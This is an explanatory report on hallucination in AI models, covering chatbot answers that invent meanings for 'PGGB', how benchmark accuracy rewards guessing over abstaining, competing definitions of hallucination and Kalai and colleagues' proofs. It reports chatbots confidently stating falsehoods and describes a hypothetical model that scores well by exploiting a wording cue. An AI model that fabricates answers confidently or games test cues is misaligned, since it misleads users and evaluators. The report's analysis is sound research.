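# Hallucination in AI models, and the failures that benchmark accuracy does not show

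## Generative models, benchmarks and accuracy

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new text, images or sound. Large language models, which produce text, are the best known kind, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. They sometimes produce text that reads well but is false. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes how three popular chatbots answered on 11 November 2025 when asked what "PGGB" stands for. The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for people who work in British film and high-end television. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match, and said it trades on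 the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

None of the three answers contained an admission of ignorance or a request for more context, either of which Kalai and colleagues would expect from a reliable human assistant. Researchers call such output hallucination. They dispute the exact definition, but the core is plausible content from a generative model that is false or unsupported by the material the model had to follow. Three answers to one question cannot show how often this happens.

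The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading models of the same generation above 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law. Over 100 independent experts wrote the report, using evidence from before December 2025. It also lists writing text without false statements, at very high reliability, among the things that most experts agree these systems cannot do. Both can be true because of what the models learn and what the examinations count.

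### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, usually by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

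p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose that after "PGGB stands for" a model gives "Perfect" a probability of 4% and "Production" 3%, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). If the model draws "Perfect", it then computes the probabilities of the next token given the text so far, including that word. "Guard" might get 10%, so the probability of "Perfect Guard" was 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.4%, before the model drew either word. Each step continues the text in a likely way, but the model does not look the acronym up unless the developer has attached a search tool.

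The probabilities come from training. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous collection of text and compares its prediction at each point with the token that comes next. The network's penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network is called a "base model".

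Base models became very good at next-token prediction early on. In the experiments in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), people were consistently worse at it than even small models of the time. But a model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer truthfully. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that the same model can be used to predict text or to generate it, and that the two uses call for different qualities.

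The text used for pretraining has no labels marking sentences as true or false, unlike the photographs labeled "cat" or "dog" that are used to train a program to tell the animals apart. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate the patterns of that language. The training penalty is calculated the same way for a web page with the wrong founding date for a guild as for one with the right date. Models can learn facts indirectly, because when many texts repeat a fact, the true continuation is also the probable one. When few texts repeat it, the model still has to assign a probability to every token.

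Developers then train the base model further, in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences. Raters compare answers, developers train a second model (the "reward model") on the raters' choices, and the reward model scores new answers. The score may instead come from a check that a program can run. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the examples of matching answers in mathematics and executing code. Such checks have become the preferred method for training models to reason, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Developers have since extended the approach to tasks where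 a verifier marks answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Training at this stage can reward truth directly, but only as far as the score tracks it. An answer key in mathematics tracks truth closely, but many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Human preference is a less reliable guide. Training on human feedback has improved truthfulness on several tests, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cautions that reward models can be imperfect proxies for truth, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

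Users usually interact with a system built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The distinction matters for test results because a system that can search the web may look up a fact that its model would get wrong on its own.

Models for other media work in a similar way. A developer can represent an image as a sequence of tokens, as Kalai and colleagues note, and train a model to predict them in order. Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it step by step, but they also learn from examples which pictures tend to go with a given caption. A speech recogniser often writes its transcript token by token, with probabilities that depend on both the recording and the words so far. In all these cases the model produces probable content, and whether that content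 is right depends on a reference outside the output, which may be the facts of the world, a document, a picture or a recording.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a standard test for models. It consists of items (the questions or tasks), a reference answer or other criterion for each item, and a grader that checks the model's response against it. Results are usually reported as one headline number. SimpleQA, for instance, is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, one of which asks in what years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

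On a multiple-choice benchmark, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare letters. Free-form answers are harder to grade because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1.5 and 3/2, or a date in different formats. Evaluators therefore often use another language model as the grader. SimpleQA's grader, for example, sorts each response into correct, incorrect or no answer. These graders also make mistakes, even in mathematics, where they sometimes mark long, wrong responses as correct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation favours what a machine can score easily, which may not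 be what the evaluator wanted to know.

The main figure reported for a benchmark is most often accuracy, the share of all test questions that the model answers correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is less certain because the items are only a sample, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. Models can also have the same average accuracy on two tasks but answer less consistently on one of them. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, repeated attempts at the same question tended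 to give the same result, and more of the variation was between questions. On the logic problems, the models were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

A response can also be an abstention, such as "I don't know", which is neither right nor wrong. Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100% of the questions, but accuracy measures only the share of correct answers. Most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing then gives a higher expected score than abstaining.

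A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be right. The usual illustration is a weather forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy, and it can be easy to achieve without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

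### More of the same, or something new

Every score also depends on where the test items came from. A common procedure is to collect data, set aside a random portion before training, and test the model on that portion. The test items are then new to the model but resemble the training data in every general respect: the same sources, the same style, the same mixture of easy and hard cases. A good score shows that the model can handle more of the same. (If the items themselves have leaked into the training data, which evaluators call contamination, the score may not show even that.)

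A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives later. Suppose a developer trains and tests a speech recogniser on studio recordings, and a hospital then runs it on telephone calls from a noisy ward. The test score measured accuracy only on studio recordings. It is harder to tell what falls outside a language model's training data, because that data covers so much of the internet, but shifts still occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance tends to fall when users write in languages other than English, which make up less of the training data. It also describes a broader "evaluation gap" between results in tests and results in practice.

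### An exam with ten questions

OpenAI compares a model graded on accuracy to a student taking a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess may earn a point but a blank never does. The comparison can include one more kind of candidate. In a hypothetical exam, three models take a test of ten yes-or-no questions about rivers, five with the answer "yes" and five with the answer "no".

The guesser has learned enough to answer six questions. It picks at random on the other four and gets two right, which is the average result. The abstainer has learned enough to answer eight and responds "I don't know" to the remaining two. The cue-reader has learned nothing about rivers, but it has learned that people who write such questions often make a "no" question by adding the word "only", as in "Does the Danube flow only through Austria?" It answers "no" whenever that word appears and "yes" otherwise. "Only"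 appears in four of the exam's five "no" questions and one of its five "yes" questions, so the rule gives eight right answers.

The examiner then rewrites the questions without the word "only" and keeps every correct answer the same. The cue-reader now answers "yes" ten times. The other two models respond as before.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Accuracy after rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
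| Guesser | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Abstainer | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Cue-reader | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 50% |

All three models have the same accuracy on the original exam, but a small change would put them in the wrong order. If the abstainer had learned one fact fewer, it would answer seven questions and decline three. Its accuracy would drop to 70%, the lowest of the three, although it would still have learned more about rivers than the guesser and given no false answers. The guesser has a one in sixteen chance of correctly guessing all four answers it hasn't learned and scoring 100%. Anyone who picked a model by accuracy on the original exam would then reject the abstainer and could easily choose the cue-reader.

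## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false answer, an answer with no basis in anything the model has learned, and several other things. The guesser in the river exam picked four answers at random and got two wrong. It hallucinated twice under the first definition and four times under the second, which also counts the two guesses that earned marks.

Differing definitions make results hard to compare. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources, five of them empirical, and did not pool their figures, in part because the sources defined hallucination differently. The sources also differed in study design, the models they covered and what they measured, so a shared definition alone would not have been enough to allow pooling.

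### From mistranslation to falsehood

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces "hallucination" to the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind. Psychiatrists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, such as Jean-Étienne Esquirol, narrowed its meaning to a false perception with no external stimulus.

In research on language generation, "hallucination" first described bad translations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this use to 2019 work by Lee and colleagues, in which small changes to an input sentence made a translation system produce text unrelated to the input. Researchers studying automatic summarization then adopted the term. Maynez and colleagues (2020) say a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the source document, even if that part is true.

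A survey by Ji and colleagues (2023) helped standardize a further distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination can't be verified from the source, and may or may not be true. Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1932 and doesn't mention traffic. A summary that gives the year as 1923 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that 40,000 cars cross the bridge each day contains an extrinsic one, even if that figure is correct.

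Even a true sentence in a summary is a hallucination if the document doesn't contain that information. People read a summary to learn what the document contains, and a true addition misleads them about that. If a summary of a witness statement adds a true detail, for example, readers will think the witness reported it.

When people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, the answers had no source to contradict, so definitions shifted towards whether the answers were true. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which excludes gibberish. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes them as cases in which a model confidently gives an untrue answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) also includes high confidence in its description. Whether confidence is a requirement or just a common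 feature affects how to classify false answers that come with a warning, such as "I think it was 1923, but I'm not sure".

The older terms stayed in use after this move, but "extrinsic" changed its meaning. The preprint that OpenAI released with its announcement and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) both use it for output that conflicts with the training data or with reality. The sentence about 40,000 cars is an extrinsic hallucination in Ji and colleagues' sense but not in the newer one, because it is true.

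### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang and colleagues (2023) sorted hallucinations by what the output fails to match. Factuality is agreement with real-world facts. Faithfulness is mainly agreement with the model's source, whether or not that source is true. If an article gives the wrong year for a bridge, a summary that repeats the year is faithful but not factual. Silently correcting the year would make the summary factual but not faithful. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can therefore improve at one while getting worse at the other.

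Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, developed this split into 11 categories for a program that detects hallucinations. Four concern factuality: misremembered facts, facts that the model has muddled or misinterpreted, invented entities, and invented claims about real entities. The other seven concern faithfulness, which Huang and colleagues had already defined broadly enough to include the user's instructions and the output's agreement with itself. They are:

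- doing a different task from the one requested
- missing a requirement, such as length or tone
- contradicting the input
- adding unsupported information
- leaving out information that the task needs
- self-contradiction
- repetition or incoherence

The list is probably too broad to serve as a definition. It counts a 300-word answer to a request for 200 words as a hallucination. It also includes omissions, which add no content that could be false. A program that checks drafts may well need to catch all of these faults, but a hallucination rate based on the full list would count invented court cases together with excess words.

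Even narrow categories are hard to apply. To build their test set, Xu and colleagues had a language model insert errors of a chosen type into correct answers. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether each error fitted its type and met some further criteria, and they agreed on about 81% of the samples. The researchers had written the definitions themselves, and the errors were generated to fit them, so less expert judges working on natural errors might well agree less often.

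### Answers with no basis

The benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang et al., 2025) separates hallucination from factuality. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data. OpenAI describes a similar definition, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, as a common alternative to its own.

Judging hallucination against the training data has the advantage of separating a model's failure to learn from flaws in its data. A model that names last year's prime minister because its training data stopped last year has reproduced its data correctly. But outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. They can test the model on material that was very likely included, such as Wikipedia, but they can rarely establish that a given statement appeared nowhere in the data.

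Li and colleagues apply the idea to answers that are true by luck. They call an answer a "procedural hallucination" if every statement in it is true but no item in the training data supports any of them. They reason that such an answer is right only by coincidence, which makes the model unreliable. The guesser's two lucky answers fit this definition well.

The formal version has problems, though. Li and colleagues' general definition counts any response outside the set of acceptable responses to a question as a hallucination. A lucky correct answer is in that set, so it is a hallucination only under the special case. The special case also requires a single training item to support the statement. Suppose one document says that the Danube flows through Vienna and another says that Vienna is the capital of Austria. A model that combines them to conclude that the Danube flows through Austria's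 capital has reasoned well. Read strictly, the special case still makes this conclusion a hallucination, because neither document supports it alone.

### Naming the reference

In a proposal first posted in December 2025, Liu and colleagues argue that most of these definitions have the same structure but leave part of it unstated. In their example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

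In their framework, an evaluator has to specify three things before calling anything a hallucination:

- **The reference world.** This is whatever determines the truth for the task, such as a document, a database, the rules of a game or the real world. Liu and colleagues call it the "reference world model".
- **The view.** This is the part of the reference world that the model can see when it answers.
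- **The conflict policy.** This determines which source wins when sources disagree.

The evaluator then breaks the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. In the Holmes example, if the policy gives the passage priority over outside knowledge, the claim "no real address" is false and the reply is a hallucination. If the policy gives the real world priority, the reply is not a hallucination.

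A model can hallucinate even when its view, the material it was given to work from, is empty. If someone asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and supplies no documents, the model has only what it learned in training, but "Haruki Murakami" is still a hallucination because the official record names Jon Fosse. Stating the view helps identify the cause of an error. A search tool may help a model that got the winner wrong from memory, but if the model already had the announcement, the problem is a different one.

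The framework unifies less than its title suggests. Claims marked "unknown" do not count as hallucinations, so the framework would exclude statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts, which Ji and colleagues call extrinsic hallucinations. The evaluator can include them by declaring the source complete, so that anything missing from it is false, as Liu and colleagues do in their own example of a summary. But the result then depends on this assumption, and few documents are complete.

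They also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. In one of their examples, an agent (a model that takes actions such as clicking) has to press "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click a "Submit" button, it is hallucinating, because it has assumed a button that does not exist. If it identifies the buttons correctly and then presses "Cancel", it has made a planning error.

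Liu and colleagues also exclude incentive errors, in which a model may have an internal signal of uncertainty but sounds confident because of its training or prompt. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, treat an overconfident guess as the standard case of hallucination. The exclusion also fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' own formula, which covers only the claims in the output. The answer "Haruki Murakami" is equally false whether the model has the wrong winner stored or is giving a confident answer despite its uncertainty. An evaluator would need evidence about what happens inside the model to tell these cases apart, and most tests collect only answers.

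### Proofs that avoid or depend on a definition

Kees van Deemter, in *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024), examined how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in systems that turn data into text. He proposed using logic to unify these classifications, but found limitations in all current thinking on the subject. One difficulty is vagueness. If a table lists tomorrow's temperature in Aberdeen as 12 °C and the system describes it as "mild", someone has to decide whether 12 °C is mild before logic can be used to classify the output.

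Kalai and colleagues cite van Deemter on responses with several vague claims. They sidestep the problem by assuming that every plausible text is either an error or valid, and they prove results that hold wherever the line between the two falls. Learning theory has long worked this way. For example, a theorem about programs that sort photographs into cats and dogs doesn't need a rule for photographs of both. To apply their results to hallucination, Kalai and colleagues count a plausible text as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. The preprint from OpenAI adds that the results cover output with no grounding in the training data. The proof assumes that the training data has no errors, and a false statement cannot be grounded in data that contains only true ones.

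This works well for a proof, but anyone who wants to count hallucinations in real output still has to decide which outputs qualify. The sets are also coarse, since a biography with one wrong date and one that is wrong throughout both count as errors.

Other proofs depend heavily on how they define hallucination. According to Cossio, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) concludes that every language model a computer can run must hallucinate. It assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, given by a function f. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f for at least one input. The proof lists every state that the models pass through in training. It then constructs f so that its value for the first input differs from the first state's output, its value for the second input differs from the second state's output, and so on down the list. No state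 on the list can therefore match f for every input.

Under this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f gives another answer. OpenAI lists the inevitability of hallucinations as a common misconception, on the grounds that a model can abstain. The two positions don't really conflict, because every model has some questions it cannot answer perfectly but can still decline to answer.

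### The dispute over the word

Some people would drop the word "hallucination" altogether. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, but a language model that gets a birthday wrong hasn't perceived anything, and OpenAI notes that the two are fundamentally different. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) prefers "confabulation" and records the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines. In medicine, patients confabulate when they fill gaps in memory with invented events that they believe are real. That is a closer match for an invented dissertation title, although it is still a human condition. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech that shows no concern for the truth. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the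 truth in order to hide it. According to the paper, "hallucination" wrongly suggests that the system is trying to report what it perceives.

Research that OpenAI cites complicates the charge that language models are indifferent to truth. It found signals inside the models that help predict whether an answer is accurate. This does not establish that the models use those signals when they answer, but it does mean that their workings are not wholly unconnected to truth. In any case, Liu and colleagues think it unrealistic to replace "hallucination" because the word is so entrenched. They are probably right, since *Nature* printed it in the title of Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper.

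### Nine hard cases

The table applies five of the definitions to cases where they might give different results. The factuality and faithfulness column follows Xu and colleagues' version of that split, and the last column follows Liu and colleagues. The user has supplied only a question or request unless the row mentions a document or a citation.

| Case | Plausible falsehood | Unfaithful to a source | Failure of factuality or faithfulness | No basis in prompt or training data | False in a named reference world |
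| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claim absent from the supplied document | No | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, if the task is to keep to the document | Only if the training data lack it too | Only if the document counts as complete |
| Lucky correct guess | No | No source to check | No | Yes | No |
| Misconception copied from training data | Yes | No source to check | Yes | No | Yes, if the reference is the real world |
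| Outdated fact | Yes | No source to check | Yes | No | Depends on the date of the reference |
| Miscounted letter | Yes | Yes, intrinsic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hedged falsehood | Only if confidence is not required | No source to check | Not settled | Not settled | Only if the hedge is a checkable claim |
| Requested fiction | Yes, if taken literally | No source to check | No | Yes, if taken literally | Depends on the reference |
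| Deliberate lie | Yes | No source to check | Yes | Yes | Yes by the formula, no by the stated aim |
| Real citation for a claim it does not support | Yes | Only if the user supplied the cited work | Yes | Yes, unless the training data make the same mistake | Yes, if the evaluator checks the citation as a claim |

Definitions of hallucination disagree most about misconceptions copied from the training data and facts that are out of date. Knowing that a false answer matches the training data doesn't help someone who wants medical advice, but it helps a developer decide whether to clean the data or change the training method. Kalai and colleagues count falsehoods in training data as one possible cause of hallucination, which is consistent with the user's view. For outdated facts, Liu and colleagues recommend using a specific version of a reference, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a given day,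 so that the evaluator can say what the answer was supposed to match.

A miscounted letter is a hallucination under every definition, although it looks more like bad arithmetic than invention. When OpenAI's researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Other chatbots did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. OpenAI classes the error as an intrinsic hallucination because the word is in the prompt. The cause has to do with how models represent words and is quite different from the cause of a wrong birthday, but a definition based on output groups the two errors together.

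A hedged falsehood is harder to classify. Under Liu and colleagues' framework, "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true" and is excluded unless the model makes the hedge precise enough to test, as in "X is 70% likely to be true". But a single false X cannot refute even that claim, so testing it requires checking the model's calibration over many answers.

A literal definition of hallucination as plausible but untrue statements would cover much of a story about an invented detective, though a person can easily tell that the story is not a hallucination. Xu and colleagues exempt creative fiction from their category of fabricated facts. Liu and colleagues' framework lets the evaluator treat the story as the reference world, so the model hallucinates if the detective's eyes change colour between chapters.

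Whether an evaluator catches a misplaced citation depends on what they check. Suppose a model writes that coffee contains caffeine and cites a real paper about bridges. An evaluator who checks only that the paper exists and that the statement is true will find no error, even though the citation falsely implies that the paper supports the statement.

### Pictures, recordings and simulated environments

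The same definitions apply outside text, but the reference changes. When a model describes a photograph, the reference is the photograph. If the model mentions a kettle in a kitchen that has none, it has hallucinated, and the mistake is plausible because most kitchens have one. The benchmark HallusionBench (Liu et al., 2024) separates two ways this can happen. In a "language hallucination", strong expectations from language override what is in the picture. In a "visual illusion", the model fails to interpret a complex picture correctly. Either could produce the kettle, so a tester has to vary the picture or the question to find out which one did. When a model generates an image, the reference is the user's request, so a blue bus is an error if the user asked for a red one. Unrealistic content, such as a purple cow, is not an error if the user asked for it.

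A transcript is judged against the recording, not against facts about the world. A faithful transcript repeats a speaker's claim that the Danube flows through Paris, and a sentence that the speech recogniser inserts but nobody spoke is a hallucination even if it is true. The boundary with ordinary mishearing is less clear. "Fifteen" in place of "fifty" has an obvious origin in the sound, while a whole invented sentence does not. It makes sense to count them separately, since a reader may guess the right number from context but has no reason to suspect the sentence.

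In medical imaging, a model's output can be faithful to its input but wrong about the world. To shorten a scan, a hospital can take fewer measurements than a full image requires and have a model fill in the rest. Many different images may fit those measurements, so the model's image can agree with all of them and still show a structure that is not in the patient's body. The body is the real reference, but an evaluator usually has to settle for an image made from a complete set of measurements.

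In a simulated environment, the reference is the simulator. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, study models that generate video of what will happen next in a game or a robot task, given the current frame and an action such as moving a paddle. They call the models they test "world models", whereas Liu and colleagues use "reference world model" for the standard a model is tested against.

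Hansen and Wang trained one such model on 200 tasks. Each task has a working simulator, so they could compare the predicted future with the true one. The model works in stages. An encoder compresses each frame into a code, a second network predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Hansen and Wang distinguish three types of hallucination, which arise at different points in this process:

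- **Perceptual hallucination.** The model misrepresents the current frame before it has predicted anything. Given a maze it has never seen, for example, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalized hallucination.** The model predicts a believable future that takes little account of the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between video clips. If the prediction error barely changes, the model was hardly using them.
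- **Scene-diverging hallucination.** Over several steps, the prediction comes to include something physically implausible. In the table-tennis game Pong, the ball may teleport back into play after a point.

The ignored action is the hardest to spot by eye. A paddle can stay still in Pong, so the video looks normal and is wrong only because the player pressed a button. The teleporting ball breaks the rules of the game whatever the player does, so a viewer who knows the rules could catch it without seeing the controls.

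### The working definition

In this report, a hallucination is plausible content from a generative model that is false or unsupported by the material it was meant to follow. Content is plausible if someone who cannot check it against the facts or that material could reasonably accept it. The definition applies regardless of cause, such as the model having learned something wrong or guessing.

Whether a true addition to a summary is a hallucination depends on what the model was "meant to follow". It is one if the task was to report the document, but not if the user also asked for background. Requested fiction is not a hallucination, because the user did not ask for facts. A lucky guess isn't one either, because the content is true and there was no document for it to depart from, though it may still be a sign of an unreliable model. Copied misconceptions and miscounted letters are hallucinations.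 So are outdated facts, provided that the evaluator has said which date the answer should be correct for.

A hedged falsehood counts as a hallucination if the response still offers it as the answer. If a bridge opened in 1932, "Probably 1923" counts, whereas "I don't know" is an abstention. A citation counts if the cited work does not support the claim, even when the claim is true. A deliberate lie also counts, because its text may be identical to an honest mistake. An investigator needs evidence from outside the answer, such as an instruction to mislead the user, to call it a lie.

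## Why generative models hallucinate

Training data contain false statements, and a model that learns from them will repeat some. Kalai and colleagues argue that cleaning the data would not solve the problem, because a model trained only on true statements should still produce false ones. They relate generating valid text to judging whether a given text is valid, which is a classification task. Statisticians have long studied why classifiers make errors, and they argue that the same causes lead to errors in generation.

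### From judging to generating

A language model can classify texts as valid or invalid without any modification. It assigns a probability to every text, so a text can be counted as valid if its probability is above a chosen threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this task "is-it-valid". Each test item is equally likely to be a valid text or an error. The valid texts come from the same source as the training data, which contains no errors, and the errors are picked at random from all plausible errors.

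The theorem uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid plausible texts and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them, which the proof assumes to be finite.
- p is the distribution of the training text. It gives errors a probability of zero.
- p̂ is the distribution that the model has learned.
- err is p̂(E), the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
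- err_iiv is the share of the tester's items that the judge gets wrong when the threshold is 1/|E|.
- T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model produces texts in T and how often the training source does.

Theorem 1 then states:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's only mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each of these errors is chosen as a test item with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

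Below the threshold, the judge's only mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Half the test items come from the training source, so the share of training text below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is within δ of that. Valid texts contribute little to the model's share, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. Adding the results for texts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

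To illustrate the theorem, suppose there are 1,000 people, the only plausible texts are statements that one of them was born on a particular day of the year, and the training source mentions everyone equally often. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V| is 1,000 and |E| is 364,000. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For the other 200 people it has learned only the names, so it spreads each person's share of the probability evenly over 365 days.

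Each of these spread-out statements has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. The judge accepts the 800 birthdays the model has learned and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements. These 200 are a fifth of the training source and therefore a tenth of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The 800 accepted statements have a total probability of 80% in both distributions, so δ is zero. According to the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because a random date is right once in 365 tries.

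The same model could avoid errors by repeating only the 800 birthdays it has learned. Those statements would then make up 100% of its output, compared with 80% of the training source, so δ would be 20% and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything avoids errors in the same way. The theorem therefore applies to every model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small.

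Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak form of miscalibration. It does not measure whether the model's statements are true. The model that repeats 800 birthdays makes only true statements, but it has a high δ because it produces them too often.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because of the penalty it minimises. Suppose a developer multiplied the probability of every text in T by the same factor and rescaled all probabilities so that they still summed to 1. For a factor very close to 1, the average penalty would change at a rate of exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a slight adjustment up or down would lower the penalty, so training has not yet minimised it, assuming the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. Charts that OpenAI reproduces for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement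 learning, though they measure a related kind of calibration, not δ itself.

The theorem covers any model that fits a probability distribution to examples, which could be images. The proof therefore does not depend on predicting one word at a time, though that can seem like the cause of hallucination because a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has little choice but to add a date.

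### Facts with no pattern

The theorem does not explain why validity is hard to judge. One cause is a lack of information. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. The correct date is in autumn. A model can learn spelling from a limited number of examples because its patterns carry over to new words, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, however many it has seen.

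Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of the result for such arbitrary facts in 2023. *Innovation* (2026) explains that their version uses an unusual definition of a fact, which is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. The newer theorem lets the analyst count any set of outputs as errors, and it adds questions and abstentions.

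Both versions are based on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that her next sighting is a new species is 20/100. The reason is that her next sighting should resemble one picked at random from her list, which has a 20/100 chance of belonging to a species found nowhere else on the list.

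Facts that appear exactly once in the training data, called singletons, can likewise be used to estimate how much the model never saw. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the data are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. The proof does not depend on the model forgetting facts it saw once.

For the proof, Kalai and colleagues assume that nature picks each correct answer at random, independently of the others. The training data then carry no information about the answers they omit, so one can imagine nature choosing those answers after training has ended. No method of training could make the judge better than chance on them. With at least 99% probability, this gives:

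err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of singletons divided by N, ignoring examples in which the answer is "I don't know". The symbol m stands for the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a singleton rate of 20% should lead to hallucination on at least 20% of birthdays. The exact minimum depends on N, the number of training examples. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 19%. With a million, the term divided by √N is nearly 12 percentage points, and the minimum falls below 8%. With ten thousand, the formula guarantees no minimum above zero. The theorem also has a companion upper bound. A calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, and picks a date at random for the rest,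 would err about 20% of the time given a billion examples.

At the other extreme, nearly all country capitals appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate and the formula's minimum error rate are both about zero. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

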